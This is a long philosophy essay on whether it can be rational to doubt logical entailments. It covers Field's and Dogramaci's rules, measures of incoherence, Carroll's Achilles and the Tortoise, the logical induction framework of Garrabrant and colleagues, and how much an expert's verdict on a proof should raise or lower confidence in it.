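The paradox that Russell found in Frege's system illustrates this. Suppose a logician's set of sentences includes the principle that every condition determines a set of exactly the things that meet it, but no sentence about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The contradiction can't be derived without such a sentence, so the logician can coherently be almost certain of the principle. When the logician reads a letter about the missing case and adds a few sentences to the set, coherence requires a credence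 of 0 in the principle. This account fits what happened to Frege better than the ordinary axioms do, since they imply that he was irrational all along. It also differs from Garber's method, which would treat the principle as an atomic sentence.

The weak point is the choice of set. If it contains every line of a long proof, the agent has to respect the whole proof, including the steps they haven't checked. If having a sentence in mind were enough to put it in the set, someone who had copied out Wiles's proof without understanding it would have to be certain of the theorem. A smaller set would remove this requirement, but then we need a reason for leaving sentences out, and the obvious reason is that the person has not yet followed the argument. Pettigrew counts it as an advantage of his own approach that it does not confine a person's reasoning at a given time to one impoverished language.

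### Obvious steps

Gilbert Harman, whose advice about mental clutter Dogramaci adopted, also questioned whether logic gives any rules for reasoning. Logic is about how claims relate to each other, while a theory of reasoning is about how people should change their beliefs. In *Consequence and normative guidance*, Steinberger (2017) sets out several objections to the most natural rule for connecting the two, which is that you should believe whatever your beliefs entail.

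There are several objections to the rule that you should believe whatever your beliefs entail. When your beliefs entail something absurd, you should usually give up one of them instead. The rule also requires anyone who accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic to believe every theorem, including those whose shortest proofs have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. Another objection is the preface paradox. Someone who writes a carefully researched book about aardvarks believes each claim in it, but knows that such books nearly always contain a mistake. They should therefore not believe that all the claims are true, even though this follows from the individual claims.

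Field proposes a rule that avoids these problems. If the claims A₁ to Aₙ together *obviously* entail B, then

P(B) ≥ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1)

Suppose you have a credence of 0.95 that the last train leaves at eleven and 0.95 that the concert ends after eleven. These obviously entail that the concert ends after the last train has left. Your credence in that must therefore be at least

0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90

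This is Adams's limit again. If your credence in the conclusion is only 0.8, you have to raise it or become less confident of a premise, and you can do either under the rule. When there are no premises, an obvious logical truth should get a credence of 1 under the formula.

The weaker rules also permit the aardvark author's credences. With 300 claims at 0.99 each, the minimum credence that all of them are true is 1 − 300 × 0.01 = −2, which is no constraint because credences can't be negative anyway.

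Field also adapts the rule to people who have no opinion about most claims. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads has probably never considered the claim that either it will land heads or there will be a war next year. The rule requires only that they not give this claim a credence below 0.5 if the question comes up. The rule also doesn't presuppose classical logic, so people who reject some classical principle because of Williams's paradoxes can apply it using the logic they prefer.

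Field calls an entailment obvious if the person ought to see it, and what counts depends both on who is reasoning and on who is judging them. One could instead list simple rules and count only single applications of them as obvious, which Field says would give "the veneer of objectivity, for better or worse". Either way, the requirement also applies to people who have missed an obvious entailment. That answers MacFarlane's complaint but leads to a different one, because a person who has overlooked an entailment cannot use Field's rule to find it. Steinberger distinguishes advice that people can follow from standards by which others can assess them, and argues that Field and MacFarlane offer standards when Harman was asking for advice.

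### Changing credences as proofs arrive

The rules so far say how credences should fit together at one time. Dogramaci thinks that such rules follow from more basic ones about reasoning, and proposes some of these. They apply to claims that you are considering, or ought to be:

- If you have evidence that puts you in a position to know a claim, you must become certain of it on the basis of that evidence.
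- If you are in a position to know that p is not true while q is false, and your credence in q is lower than in p, you must raise the one or lower the other on the basis of that knowledge.
- If you are in a position to know that exactly one of several claims is true, you must adjust your credences in them until they add up to 1.

A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid committed the murder, and that they did not do it together, can follow the last rule without using any theorem of probability. Dogramaci says "in a position to know" where Hacking said "know", because otherwise people could escape any rule by refusing to believe the relevant fact. The rule also needs the phrase "on the basis of", because a rule about the resulting credences alone would allow some bad reasoning. For example, a student who becomes certain of a theorem because the lecturer has neat handwriting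 has the credence that the proof supports, but has not reasoned well.

Dogramaci assumes that nobody is in a position to know a remote consequence without a proof, so these rules permit doubts about hard theorems. As stated, that assumption is too strict, because most people who know that Fermat's last theorem is true learned it from someone else and have never seen the proof.

Dogramaci's rules also give little guidance on credences before a proof is found. They specify when people should become certain, but Dogramaci finds it hard to say when certainty is *not* appropriate, and offers no rule for how half a proof, or ten years of failed attempts, should change a credence. Because the rules require certainty of anything a person is in a position to know, they face the same problem as Hacking's rule. They imply that Christensen either should have bet his house on the theorem he had proved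 or didn't know it.

Galema shows how a formal system could track reasoning, though only for beliefs, not credences. Evidence carries a label that records how it was derived. If t₁ is a justification for "if p then q" and t₂ is a justification for p, then combining them gives a justification for q. An agent who has both but has not combined them need not explicitly believe q. When two beliefs contradict each other, the labels help trace the contradiction to its source. These labels would also distinguish the person who learned the two entailments on Monday and Tuesday from someone who had put them together.

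### Conceding incoherence and measuring it

All these proposals try to show that a rational person can doubt an entailment without being incoherent in any sense that matters. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, instead accept that the doubt is incoherent and suggest measuring how incoherent it is.

Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast this with a device of I. J. Good's, which keeps the ordinary axioms by hiding something from the agent. Good imagined a statistician with an assistant, whom he called the Statistician's Stooge. The assistant looks up a remote digit of π, seals it in an envelope, and tells the statistician only that the envelope contains a digit from 0 to 9. The statistician can coherently give each candidate a credence of 1/10, because nothing in the description makes any of them logically impossible. But once the assistant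 reveals that the number is a particular digit of π, coherence again requires certainty. They describe the device as a failure of total evidence, the principle that people should use everything they know. Savage's bettor already knows which position in π the bet is about, and would have to ignore that to use Good's device.

We can measure incoherence by dividing the loss a bookie could guarantee by the total stakes. The agent with credences of 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B was certain to lose at least 20 cents on two one-dollar bets, so their rate of incoherence is 0.20 / 2, or 0.1. This is also the smallest change to each credence that would make the agent coherent, since it would bring both to 0.8.

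Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane apply the idea to someone who learns about the number 2/π by sampling. One way to sample is an experiment that the Comte de Buffon devised in the eighteenth century. If you drop a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines one needle length apart, the chance that it crosses a line is exactly 2/π, or about 0.6366. A coherent agent who knows this already knows the chance to every decimal place and learns nothing about it by dropping needles.

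Suppose a less well-informed person treats 2/π as an unknown chance anywhere from 0 to 1. At first, they will buy or sell a ticket worth 2/π dollars for 50 cents. A bookie who knows the number can buy the ticket from them and make a certain profit of almost 14 cents. The person then drops the needle repeatedly and updates by Bayes' theorem, as they would to estimate the bias of a coin. Their price will typically be wrong by about 5 cents after 100 drops and by about half a cent after 10,000. Their credences are incoherent throughout, but this ordinary updating makes them steadily less so. This is a better answer to Savage than Good's, because the person knows all along which number they are estimating.

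The measure has limits as a guide. Without knowing 2/π, the person can only estimate their own rate of incoherence. The measure can also give sensible doubt and wild guessing the same average rate. Someone who gives each candidate for a digit of π a credence of 1/10 will sell a one-dollar bet on the correct digit for 10 cents, so their rate is 0.9. Someone who picks a digit at random and becomes certain of it has a rate of 0 if they are right and 1 if they are wrong, which also averages 0.9. The first person does much better on the accuracy score described earlier. Dividing the guaranteed loss by something other than the total stakes would give different figures, so the choice of scale needs its own justification.

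### Achilles and the Tortoise

All the weaker rules face a worry raised in the 2011 LessWrong discussion *two puzzles on rationality of defeat*, that someone "licensed to disbelieve entailments" could resist the argument for any rule of rationality. The participant who defended tolerating such disbelief replied that he had adopted the theory of credences voluntarily, as a tool for thinking better, and would only harm himself by rejecting an argument he had recognised as valid. But this reply is also an argument, and a doubter could reject its conclusion in the same way.

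Lewis Carroll had told a story about such a doubter in 1895. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a simple piece of geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true, but the Tortoise still does not accept Z. Achilles adds that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise accepts this as well. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles is still writing down premises.

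Adding premises can't help the Tortoise, because it never draws a conclusion from the premises it has. Garber made modus ponens a rule of his system for the same reason. In terms of credences, the Tortoise might be certain of A, B and C and have a credence of 0.5 in Z. Under Hacking's original rule, it might defend that credence by saying that it does not know that Z follows. It could not do so under Field's rule or Dogramaci's, because the step is obvious and the Tortoise is in a position to know that Z is true.

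The Tortoise could still ask why it should obey Field's rule. Field's answer does not depend on another argument. In his view, using a logic partly consists in having the habit of adjusting one's credences when someone points out a simple inference. A person who lacks the habit is not using that logic, whatever they say about it, but we can still judge them by the logic we think best. This will not persuade the Tortoise, and no argument could, but its refusal to reason does not weaken the rule's authority over everyone else.

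Being allowed to doubt hard entailments doesn't allow someone to doubt every argument for a rule. A person with a credence of 2 in some claim, for example, will pay two dollars for a bet that returns at most one, and so will lose at least a dollar. Each step is obvious, so anyone who has followed the argument has to accept its conclusion. The argument that all logical truths should have a credence of 1 may also be short. But a person can accept that principle without knowing that a particular claim is a logical truth, just as someone can know that all primes above 2 are odd without knowing which large numbers are prime.

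Requiring obvious steps therefore seems to be enough to prevent a slide into doubting everything. But it may also amount to requiring omniscience, since a chain of obvious steps can reach any consequence in first-order logic. Field replies that the rule obliges a person to take only the first step. Taking it obliges them to take the second, and so on, so a long proof creates at most a chain of "potential obligations". Most hard proofs don't create even that, because they depend on thinking of the right case to consider, which no rule obliges anyone to do. This explains why the student of 1990 was free to doubt Fermat's last theorem.

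This weaker rule does not help a reader who has just worked through a proof of 1,000 steps. Because they have taken every step, the rule requires them to find each line at least as credible as the one before, so if they were certain of the axioms, they must be certain of the theorem. Yet a reader with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per step could reasonably end with a credence of about 0.87, as in the earlier calculation, which is a fall of 0.13. If their credence fell evenly, it fell by only 0.00013 at each step. By the measure above, their rate of incoherence is then 0.000065 for any two neighbouring lines but 0.065 for the proof as a whole.

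Field's rule would need a small change to permit this. We could count each obvious step as an extra premise with a little uncertainty, as Garber's condition does for a single entailment. With an uncertainty of 1 in 100,000 per step, a reader who was certain of the axioms would need a credence of at least 0.99 in the theorem after 1,000 steps. At 1 in 1,000 per step, the minimum would be 0, so the rule would not constrain the reader. The allowance also needs an upper limit, or the Tortoise could claim an uncertainty of one half about a single step. How much uncertainty a reader should allow depends on how often they make mistakes on steps of that kind, which they can learn only from evidence about their own reasoning.

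## Forecasting proofs before they are found: logical induction

The rules so far give little guidance on what credence an entailment should get before anyone has proved it. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this complaint about Hacking's approach and offer what they call a partial solution. They evaluate a whole sequence of credences, which a reasoner revises each day as proofs arrive.

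Garrabrant and colleagues use a weaker standard than the Dutch book argument does. Under that argument, credences are irrational if some bookie could exploit them, even one who knows far more logic than the agent. The weaker standard requires only that no *efficient* betting strategy can make unlimited money from the credences while risking a limited amount.

### Prices, proofs and traders

Proofs come from a **deductive process**, which releases a finite set of sentences each day. A computer must be able to generate these sets, and each must contain the one before. For example, a process could release on day n every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. One can also picture the process as mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a curated database.

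As in the Dutch book argument, the reasoner's credences are prices at which it has to buy or sell shares. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

A **trader** is a computer program that places orders each day based on that day's prices and all earlier ones. The time it takes to compute its strategy for day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change smoothly with the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying at 49.99 cents to selling at 50.

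Many shares take a long time to pay out, and some never do, so the theory must include a way to value them in the meantime. An assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences is a plausible world on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence released by day n true. Some plausible worlds are logically impossible, but the deductive process has not yet released enough sentences to exclude them. Plausible worlds resemble Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, except that only the deductive process can rule them out.

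Let Tᵢ be the trader's deals on day i, including the cash paid or received. The trader exploits the prices if the set of all values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W plausible on day n,

is bounded below but not above. Such a trader is never down by more than some fixed sum in any plausible world, while its best plausible result grows without limit. A sequence of prices is a **logical inductor** if a computer can calculate it and no efficient trader exploits it.

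### One entailment in the market

In this language, "A implies B" means "not A, or B". If the axioms prove it, then A and the axioms together entail B.

Suppose A implies B but nobody has proved it yet, and the prices are those of the agent the bookie exploited earlier, 90 cents for A and 70 cents for B. A trader, like the bookie, can sell one share in A and buy one in B. It then gains at least 20 cents unless A is true and B is false, in which case it loses 80 cents.

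Until there is a proof, worlds in which A is true and B is false remain plausible, and a trader who repeated the deal every day would have unlimited losses in them. Once the process releases "A implies B", those worlds are ruled out, and each deal is worth at least 20 cents in every remaining world. A trader who starts then will be at least $200 up after 1,000 days. If A stayed 20 cents more expensive than B forever, the trader's profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor cannot price them that way.

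The logical induction criterion covers every efficient trading program, including those that do nothing until some arbitrary day and then start selling A and buying B. Whenever the proof that A entails B appears, some of these programs happen to start after it, so nobody has to know about the entailment, as the bookie did.

The price of "A implies B" itself can be almost anything at first. In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, it is 0 on any day when no trader's strategy involves the sentence. But once traders deal in it, its price has to fit the others. Suppose it has risen to 95 cents while A still costs 90 and B costs 70. A trader can sell one share in A and one in "A implies B", and buy one in B, for a net receipt of

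$0.90 + $0.95 − $0.70 = $1.15

The trader will never owe more than a dollar on balance. If both of the sentences it sold are true, it owes two dollars, but B is then true as well and pays one back. So the deal makes at least 15 cents in every plausible world, even though nobody has proved anything about A or B. In the long run, the prices must therefore come close to satisfying

P(B) ≥ P(A) + P("A implies B") − 1

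The same limit followed from Garber's condition, which he imposed as a rule. Here it holds because a program could profit from any lasting violation. With A at 90 cents and the implication at 95, B must cost about 85 cents or more. If B is near that minimum and the price of the implication rises before there is a proof, the price of B has to rise or the price of A has to fall.

Once the proof appears, a share in "A implies B" is worth a dollar in every plausible world. If its price then settled at 95 cents, a trader buying one share a day would gain 5 cents a day forever. The price must therefore tend to a dollar, though not necessarily soon after the proof appears.

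### How to set prices that no trader can exploit

There are infinitely many traders, and it is not obvious that any computable prices could withstand all of them. The algorithm combines the traders into one and chooses prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

The logical induction algorithm first lists every efficient trader by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit. If a program exceeds its limit on some day, it places no order that day. Each trader then gets copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy scales down its orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world.

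The algorithm adds up the orders of all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars the weight

2^(−k−b)

Trader k joins only on day k, so the algorithm can calculate each day's total. With these weights, all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any one trader could exploit the prices, this combined trader could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profit and lose at most $2 on the others. Therefore, if the combined trader cannot exploit the prices, no trader on the list can.

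We can find them using a rule for adjusting prices. For each sentence, the rule takes the current price, adds the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at the current prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed point theorem says that any continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. For example, if the combined trader would buy 3 × (0.6 − price) shares in a sentence, the price doesn't change at 60 cents, because the trader would buy nothing. If the trader would buy two shares at any price, the price stays the same only at a dollar.

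At a fixed point, the combined trader buys only at a dollar and sells only at nothing, so it can't gain in any world. A computer may be unable to hit the fixed point exactly, but it can try one list of prices after another until it finds one at which the trader's gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. The gains over all days then add up to at most

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar

The combined trader therefore doesn't exploit these prices, and neither does any other efficient trader.

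The argument depends on traders responding smoothly to prices, because Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous rules. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, they would trade at every price. When they have to respond smoothly, there is a price at which their orders cancel, and over a series of such sentences, these prices approach 50 cents.

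### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges to a single number. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share.

The prices converge to coherent probabilities. In the limit, every theorem gets 1, every sentence that the axioms refute gets 0, and no claim gets a higher probability than any of its consequences. A reasoner with these limiting credences would be logically omniscient, at least about what follows from the axioms. Field proved that no program could assign coherent credences to all of arithmetic without ruling out some very simple axioms. The theory is consistent with this result because a program calculates only each day's prices, which may be incoherent,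 and no program can calculate all the limits. The ideal that Christensen and Smithies discussed therefore has a role in the theory as a limit that the reasoner approaches but never reaches.

A simpler method could also reach the right verdict on every theorem eventually, by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and raising it to 1 when a proof turned up. But logical inductors often assign high credence to theorems well before a proof is found. If a computer can efficiently list a sequence of provable sentences, the credence a logical inductor gives the nth sentence on day n tends to 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

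For example, take a slow program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, and suppose the axioms can't prove that it always does. They can still prove it for any particular input, because one can run the program and see what it prints. The run for input n might take until day 2ⁿ. But if the price of "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" kept falling below 95 cents on day n, a trader could buy one share, wait for the run to finish, collect a profit of at least 5 cents, and then buy another. It would never risk more than a dollar, and its profit would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked some of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims and came to trust the rest.

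A similar theorem applies to entailments. Suppose a computer can efficiently list pairs of claims, Aₙ and Bₙ, where each Aₙ provably implies its Bₙ. Then any amount by which the price of Aₙ on day n exceeds that of Bₙ shrinks to zero as n grows. For instance, if an error in one program always causes a second program to print 0, the prices will come to reflect this even for inputs on which nobody has run either program. This is the result that bears most directly on doubts about entailment, because it covers entailments that nobody has yet proved. However, it guarantees a small gap only for pairs sufficiently late in the list, and doesn't indicate whether any given pair is late enough.

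When a list contains both true and false sentences and no efficient method can tell them apart, even by using the market prices, the price of each new sentence tends to the proportion that are true. If remote digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" will be close to 10 cents until someone computes the digit. Earlier theories allowed Savage's bettor to have a credence of 1/10 in each candidate, but logical induction also gives a reason for it, since a simple program could eventually profit by trading against other prices.

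### Trusting later credences

A reasoner can also have credences about its own future credences, because the language can describe the program that sets the prices. If sentences of a certain kind predictably rose from 50 to 70 cents, a trader could buy them at the lower price and sell them later. A logical inductor therefore comes to set today's price approximately equal to the price it expects, on average, at any given later time.

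A reasoner can expect its later credence to equal its current one without trusting its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reasoner that has a credence of 0.5 in a claim and is sure that it will later work out the answer and then believe the opposite. It expects to give the claim a credence of 0 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, so its expected later credence is 0.5, the same as now.

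They prove a stronger result that excludes this. Roughly, the current credence in a sentence, conditional on its later price being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if the sentence looks unlikely now. The result needs an exception for sentences about their own later price. For example, the sentence "my price next week will be below 0.95" is false if that price is above 0.95. The theorem handles such sentences by letting the present credence depend on the later price only to limited precision.

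Formal systems cannot trust themselves in this way. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove, of every sentence, that the sentence is true if the system proves it. A logical inductor avoids the problem because it needs only high confidence, not proof. Its trust extends only to its own later credences, though, and the self-trust theorem doesn't determine how much weight it should give to another reasoner's claims.

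### No deadline, and no practical algorithm

All of these results concern the long run. One could replace the prices of the first billion days with nonsense, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a limited time. The criterion therefore never rules out the credences that someone has on a particular day, which are what Savage and the student of 1990 needed help with.

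Nor can anyone calculate how long to wait. Suppose a computer could work out, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price of the sentence would be within that margin of 1 if the sentence were provable. It could then settle whether any sentence S is provable by doing two things at once:

- It searches for a proof of S. If it finds one, the answer is yes.
- It watches the price of S. If the price is ever too low after the calculated day, the answer is no.

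One of these must eventually succeed. If S is provable, the search finds a proof. Another theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that if S isn't provable, its price settles below 1, so the computer will detect this for some small enough margin. The computer would then have a mechanical test for whether a sentence follows from the axioms, and no such test exists for axioms that include enough arithmetic.

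The algorithm is also too slow to use. Each day it runs a growing number of traders and tests each candidate list of prices against every assignment of true or false to the traded sentences, and the number of assignments doubles with each added sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They hope it will inspire usable methods that resemble it, as some practical machine learning methods resemble Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can carry out.

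The algorithm also spreads its effort over every sentence in the language and can't concentrate on a question that someone cares about. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking, but logical induction doesn't account for whether computing a digit of π is worth $50.

It is also unclear how well logical induction handles suppositions that turn out to be impossible. A mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have mentioned elliptic curves with unusual properties, not that 1 equals 2. A logical inductor that had not yet seen a proof might well have given a similar answer, but no theorem guarantees this.

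As for Garber's problem of old evidence, a logical inductor does get better at finding patterns in facts it already has. But it finds them by trying every efficient program, which explains little about how a physicist comes up with a theory like Einstein's. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of reasoning for agents that are part of the world they reason about, still lists logical uncertainty among the major open problems.

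### Sentences that no proof will settle

A known procedure can settle any claim about a digit of π, so a share in such a claim will eventually either pay out or become worthless. A share in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute will never do either. One example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. In a market based on ZFC, there will always be plausible worlds in which the hypothesis is true and others in which it is false.

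The price of such a sentence settles strictly between 0 and 1. It can't fall to 0 because a trader could then exploit the market by spending 50 cents on a share when the price drops to 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops to 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than a dollar in all, but would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth a dollar in some plausible world.

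Beyond this, the criterion gives little guidance. The price must be consistent with the prices of related sentences, and it has a minimum that depends on the length of the shortest program that writes out the sentence, but that minimum may be tiny. One logical inductor could converge to 0.2 for the continuum hypothesis and another to 0.8. The guarantee of early confidence applies to provable sentences, and the guarantee about frequencies applies to sentences that the axioms prove or disprove.

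ZFC entails neither the continuum hypothesis nor its negation, so a middling price for the hypothesis doesn't express doubt about what ZFC entails. To price an entailment claim, the market needs a sentence such as "there is a proof of this theorem from ZFC", which can be expressed in arithmetic by coding proofs as numbers. The student of 1990 would then have two prices, 0.9 for Fermat's last theorem and 0.8 for the existence of a proof from ZFC. Such a proof exists, so both prices would tend to 1 in a market based on ZFC.

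If there had been no proof, the second price would never have fallen to 0. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if ZFC could prove that it does *not* prove some sentence, it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it cannot do this unless it is inconsistent. ZFC therefore never refutes the claim that a proof exists, and the price of that claim stays above 0 for ever. However, if there is no proof, the price of "there is a proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols" on day n tends to 0, and the same is true for any other limit a computer can calculate, however fast it grows. The reasoner thus stops expecting a proof within any such limit, but never becomes certain that the entailment fails.

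### What happens if a released sentence is false

The theory assumes that the deductive process is infallible. Garrabrant and colleagues call the sentences it releases "trusted statements", and a world counts as plausible only if every one of them is true in it. But the people and machines that produce proofs make mistakes, so it matters what the definitions imply when the process releases a false sentence.

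Sometimes the process will never release anything that contradicts the false sentence. Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't refute the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", so adding that sentence to a process that releases the theorems of Peano arithmetic would not cause a contradiction. Its price would tend to 1, as if it were an axiom, and so would the prices of its consequences. Since released sentences stay released, nothing could ever bring these prices down. The price on day n of "there is no contradiction with a proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols" would also tend to 1 as n grows. The reasoner would eventually be nearly certain both that a contradiction exists and that any proof of it has more than 2ⁿ symbols.

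A false sentence that the axioms can refute has a more drastic effect. Suppose the process wrongly releases "A implies B" on day 50, and by day 80 it has correctly released both A and "not B". No assignment of "true" and "false" makes all three sentences true, so from day 80 there are no plausible worlds.

A trader exploits the market only if the plausible values of its holdings have no upper limit. After day 79 there are no worlds in which to value the holdings, so no new values are added. The values from the first 79 days have an upper limit because the trader has dealt in only a limited number of shares, so the trader doesn't exploit the market. This is true of every trader, whatever the prices are. A reasoner could set every price to 0 from day 80 onwards, or pick prices at random from a fixed table, and would still count as a logical inductor.

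The algorithm that sets the prices also fails. To keep a trader within its budget, it has to find the plausible world in which the trader's order does worst, and no plausible worlds remain.

This is a new form of the logician's rule that a contradiction entails everything. A single refutable error is enough, because a process that releases all the consequences of the axioms will eventually contradict it. Mathematicians who find that two published theorems contradict each other look for the mistake and withdraw a theorem, but the process can't withdraw anything.

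One remedy is to release a weaker sentence, such as "the referee accepted a proof that A implies B", which can be true even if the referee was wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the released sentences need not be about mathematics and could even describe a webcam image, though they leave this idea for later work. With such reports, prices could come to reflect how often a fallible referee had been right. But the traders who push prices that way profit when the deductive process settles the referee's claims, so the market would still need a separate, error-free source of proofs.

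## How an authority's word changes confidence in an entailment

Logical induction depends on a source of proofs that never makes a mistake, and someone who relies on a mathematician has no such source. John Locke described that person's position in 1690, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*. One man works through the demonstration that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles and sees how each step connects with the next, so he has certain knowledge. Another man has never looked at the demonstration but accepts the result because "a mathematician, a man of credit" affirms it. Locke says the second man has probability. His belief rests on the mathematician's habit of telling the truth about such things rather than on anything about triangles.

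Locke's considerations for deciding how far to trust testimony include the number of witnesses, their honesty, their skill and any contrary testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) discusses a simpler rule that may be enough for everyday matters: a hearer may accept what a speaker asserts unless there is some special reason to object. This works well for asking a stranger the way to a petrol station, because few people lie about that and most who answer know. With a long proof, an honest expert may still have missed a mistake, so the hearer needs some idea of how often that happens.

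### What an expert's verdict is worth

Suppose a mathematician calls a valid proof valid with probability 0.99, and an invalid one valid with probability 0.1. An agent who can't follow the proof has a credence of 0.5 that it is valid, treating this as a claim like any other, as Garber did with entailment. If the mathematician calls it valid, Bayes' theorem gives a new credence of

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

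If the agent had already checked the proof and reached 0.9, the same verdict would raise the credence to 0.99. Hume's mathematicians gained confidence from their friends' approval in much the same way. But if the expert says that the proof fails, the agent who was at 0.9 drops to

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09

The rejection has a much larger effect than the approval. This expert is about ten times as likely to approve a valid proof as an invalid one, but 90 times as likely to reject an invalid proof as a valid one.

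These are credences in the proof, and the conclusion may follow from the premises even if the proof is bad. If the agent's credence that it follows given a bad proof is 0.8, as in the earlier example of a long proof, the rejection lowers their credence in the entailment only from 0.98 to 0.82.

The effect of an expert's approval also depends on the starting credence. Locke describes a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes gets so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. The king had believed the ambassador's other strange tales, but decided that this one was a lie. Someone with a credence of 0.001 that an amateur's proof of a famous conjecture is valid would reach only about 0.01 after our expert approved it. That is the right response to the evidence, even though some such proofs will be valid, just as the ambassador's story was true.

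All this assumes that the agent and the expert miss flaws independently, so that the expert is no more likely to miss a flaw the agent missed than one the agent caught. This is often false, because subtle flaws tend to fool everyone. Suppose the expert would miss half of the flaws that got past the agent, rather than a tenth. Approval then raises the agent's confidence from 0.9 to only 0.95, and rejection lowers it to 0.15.

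The expert must also have examined the proof. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* how a journal turned down a sixty-page argument that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer explained that claimed proofs of this result almost always contain an error, but did not look for one in this argument. Fukui calls this a forecast, not a finding. The reviewer would presumably have said the same about a valid proof, so the reply gave no new reason for doubt to anyone who already knew how earlier attempts had gone. The forecast was still correct, because when Fukui followed the reviewer's advice and rewrote the argument in Lean, the last step turned out to need a claim the paper had never proved.

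### How often experts are right

The figures of 0.99 and 0.1 are invented, and the limited evidence suggests they are too generous. *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2014) combines two studies in which 20 mathematicians judged the same pair of short arguments from elementary number theory. Other researchers had chosen one as plainly valid and the other as invalid. Of the 20 mathematicians, 14 accepted the valid argument and 8 accepted the invalid one. The word of an expert with those rates would change the agent's confidence far less.

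| Credence before | Verdict | Credence after, invented rates | Credence after, rates of the 20 mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Valid | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | Valid | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | Invalid | 0.09 | 0.82 |

Two arguments are too few to establish general error rates, and some of the disagreement may not have been error. In a larger study that Weber and colleagues describe, 109 mathematicians judged an argument for a standard formula in calculus. The argument swapped the order of two operations, which is not allowed in general but is allowed in this case, and it didn't explain why. Twenty-nine accepted the argument and 80 rejected it. When the researchers pointed out the swap, 24 of the 29 said that it was not enough to make the argument invalid. The mathematicians had different standards for what a proof may leave out. An expert who calls a proof invalid may therefore mean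 that a step is wrong or only that it is unexplained, and an unexplained step is a much weaker reason to doubt the entailment.

### Experts who share a source

One expert's approval can raise the agent's confidence from 0.5 to 0.91, and approval from several should raise it further. If five experts with the invented rates checked the proof independently and all approved it, the chance that it was invalid would be only about 1 in 95,000.

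Now suppose that the five all accept the proof because one referee did. If they simply repeat the referee's verdict, hearing from all five is worth exactly as much as hearing from the referee, and the agent stays at 0.91. Perhaps each also glances through the proof and has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw that the referee missed. The chance that all five endorse an invalid proof is then

0.1 × 0.95⁵ = 0.077

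If the five experts never object to a valid proof that the referee has accepted, the agent's credence rises to 0.93, which is barely higher than it would be from the referee's verdict alone.

Locke made the same point about historical testimony, writing that "no probability can rise higher than its first original". When hundreds of writers cite a single witness, their number does not strengthen the testimony, and repetition may even weaken it, because people misquote one another. Locke compared this with a rule of English law under which a court would accept an attested copy of a record but not a copy of the copy.

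Mathematicians rely on one another in ways that can create chains of trust. In a survey that Weber and colleagues report, 72% of 118 research mathematicians agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof correct because a journal had published it. In another survey, of 54 mathematicians who had refereed papers, 39% agreed and 41% disagreed that it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a submitted proof because they trusted its author. If a reader trusts the journal, its editor trusts the referee, and the referee trusts the author, the proof seems to have several endorsements, though perhaps only the author has checked it.

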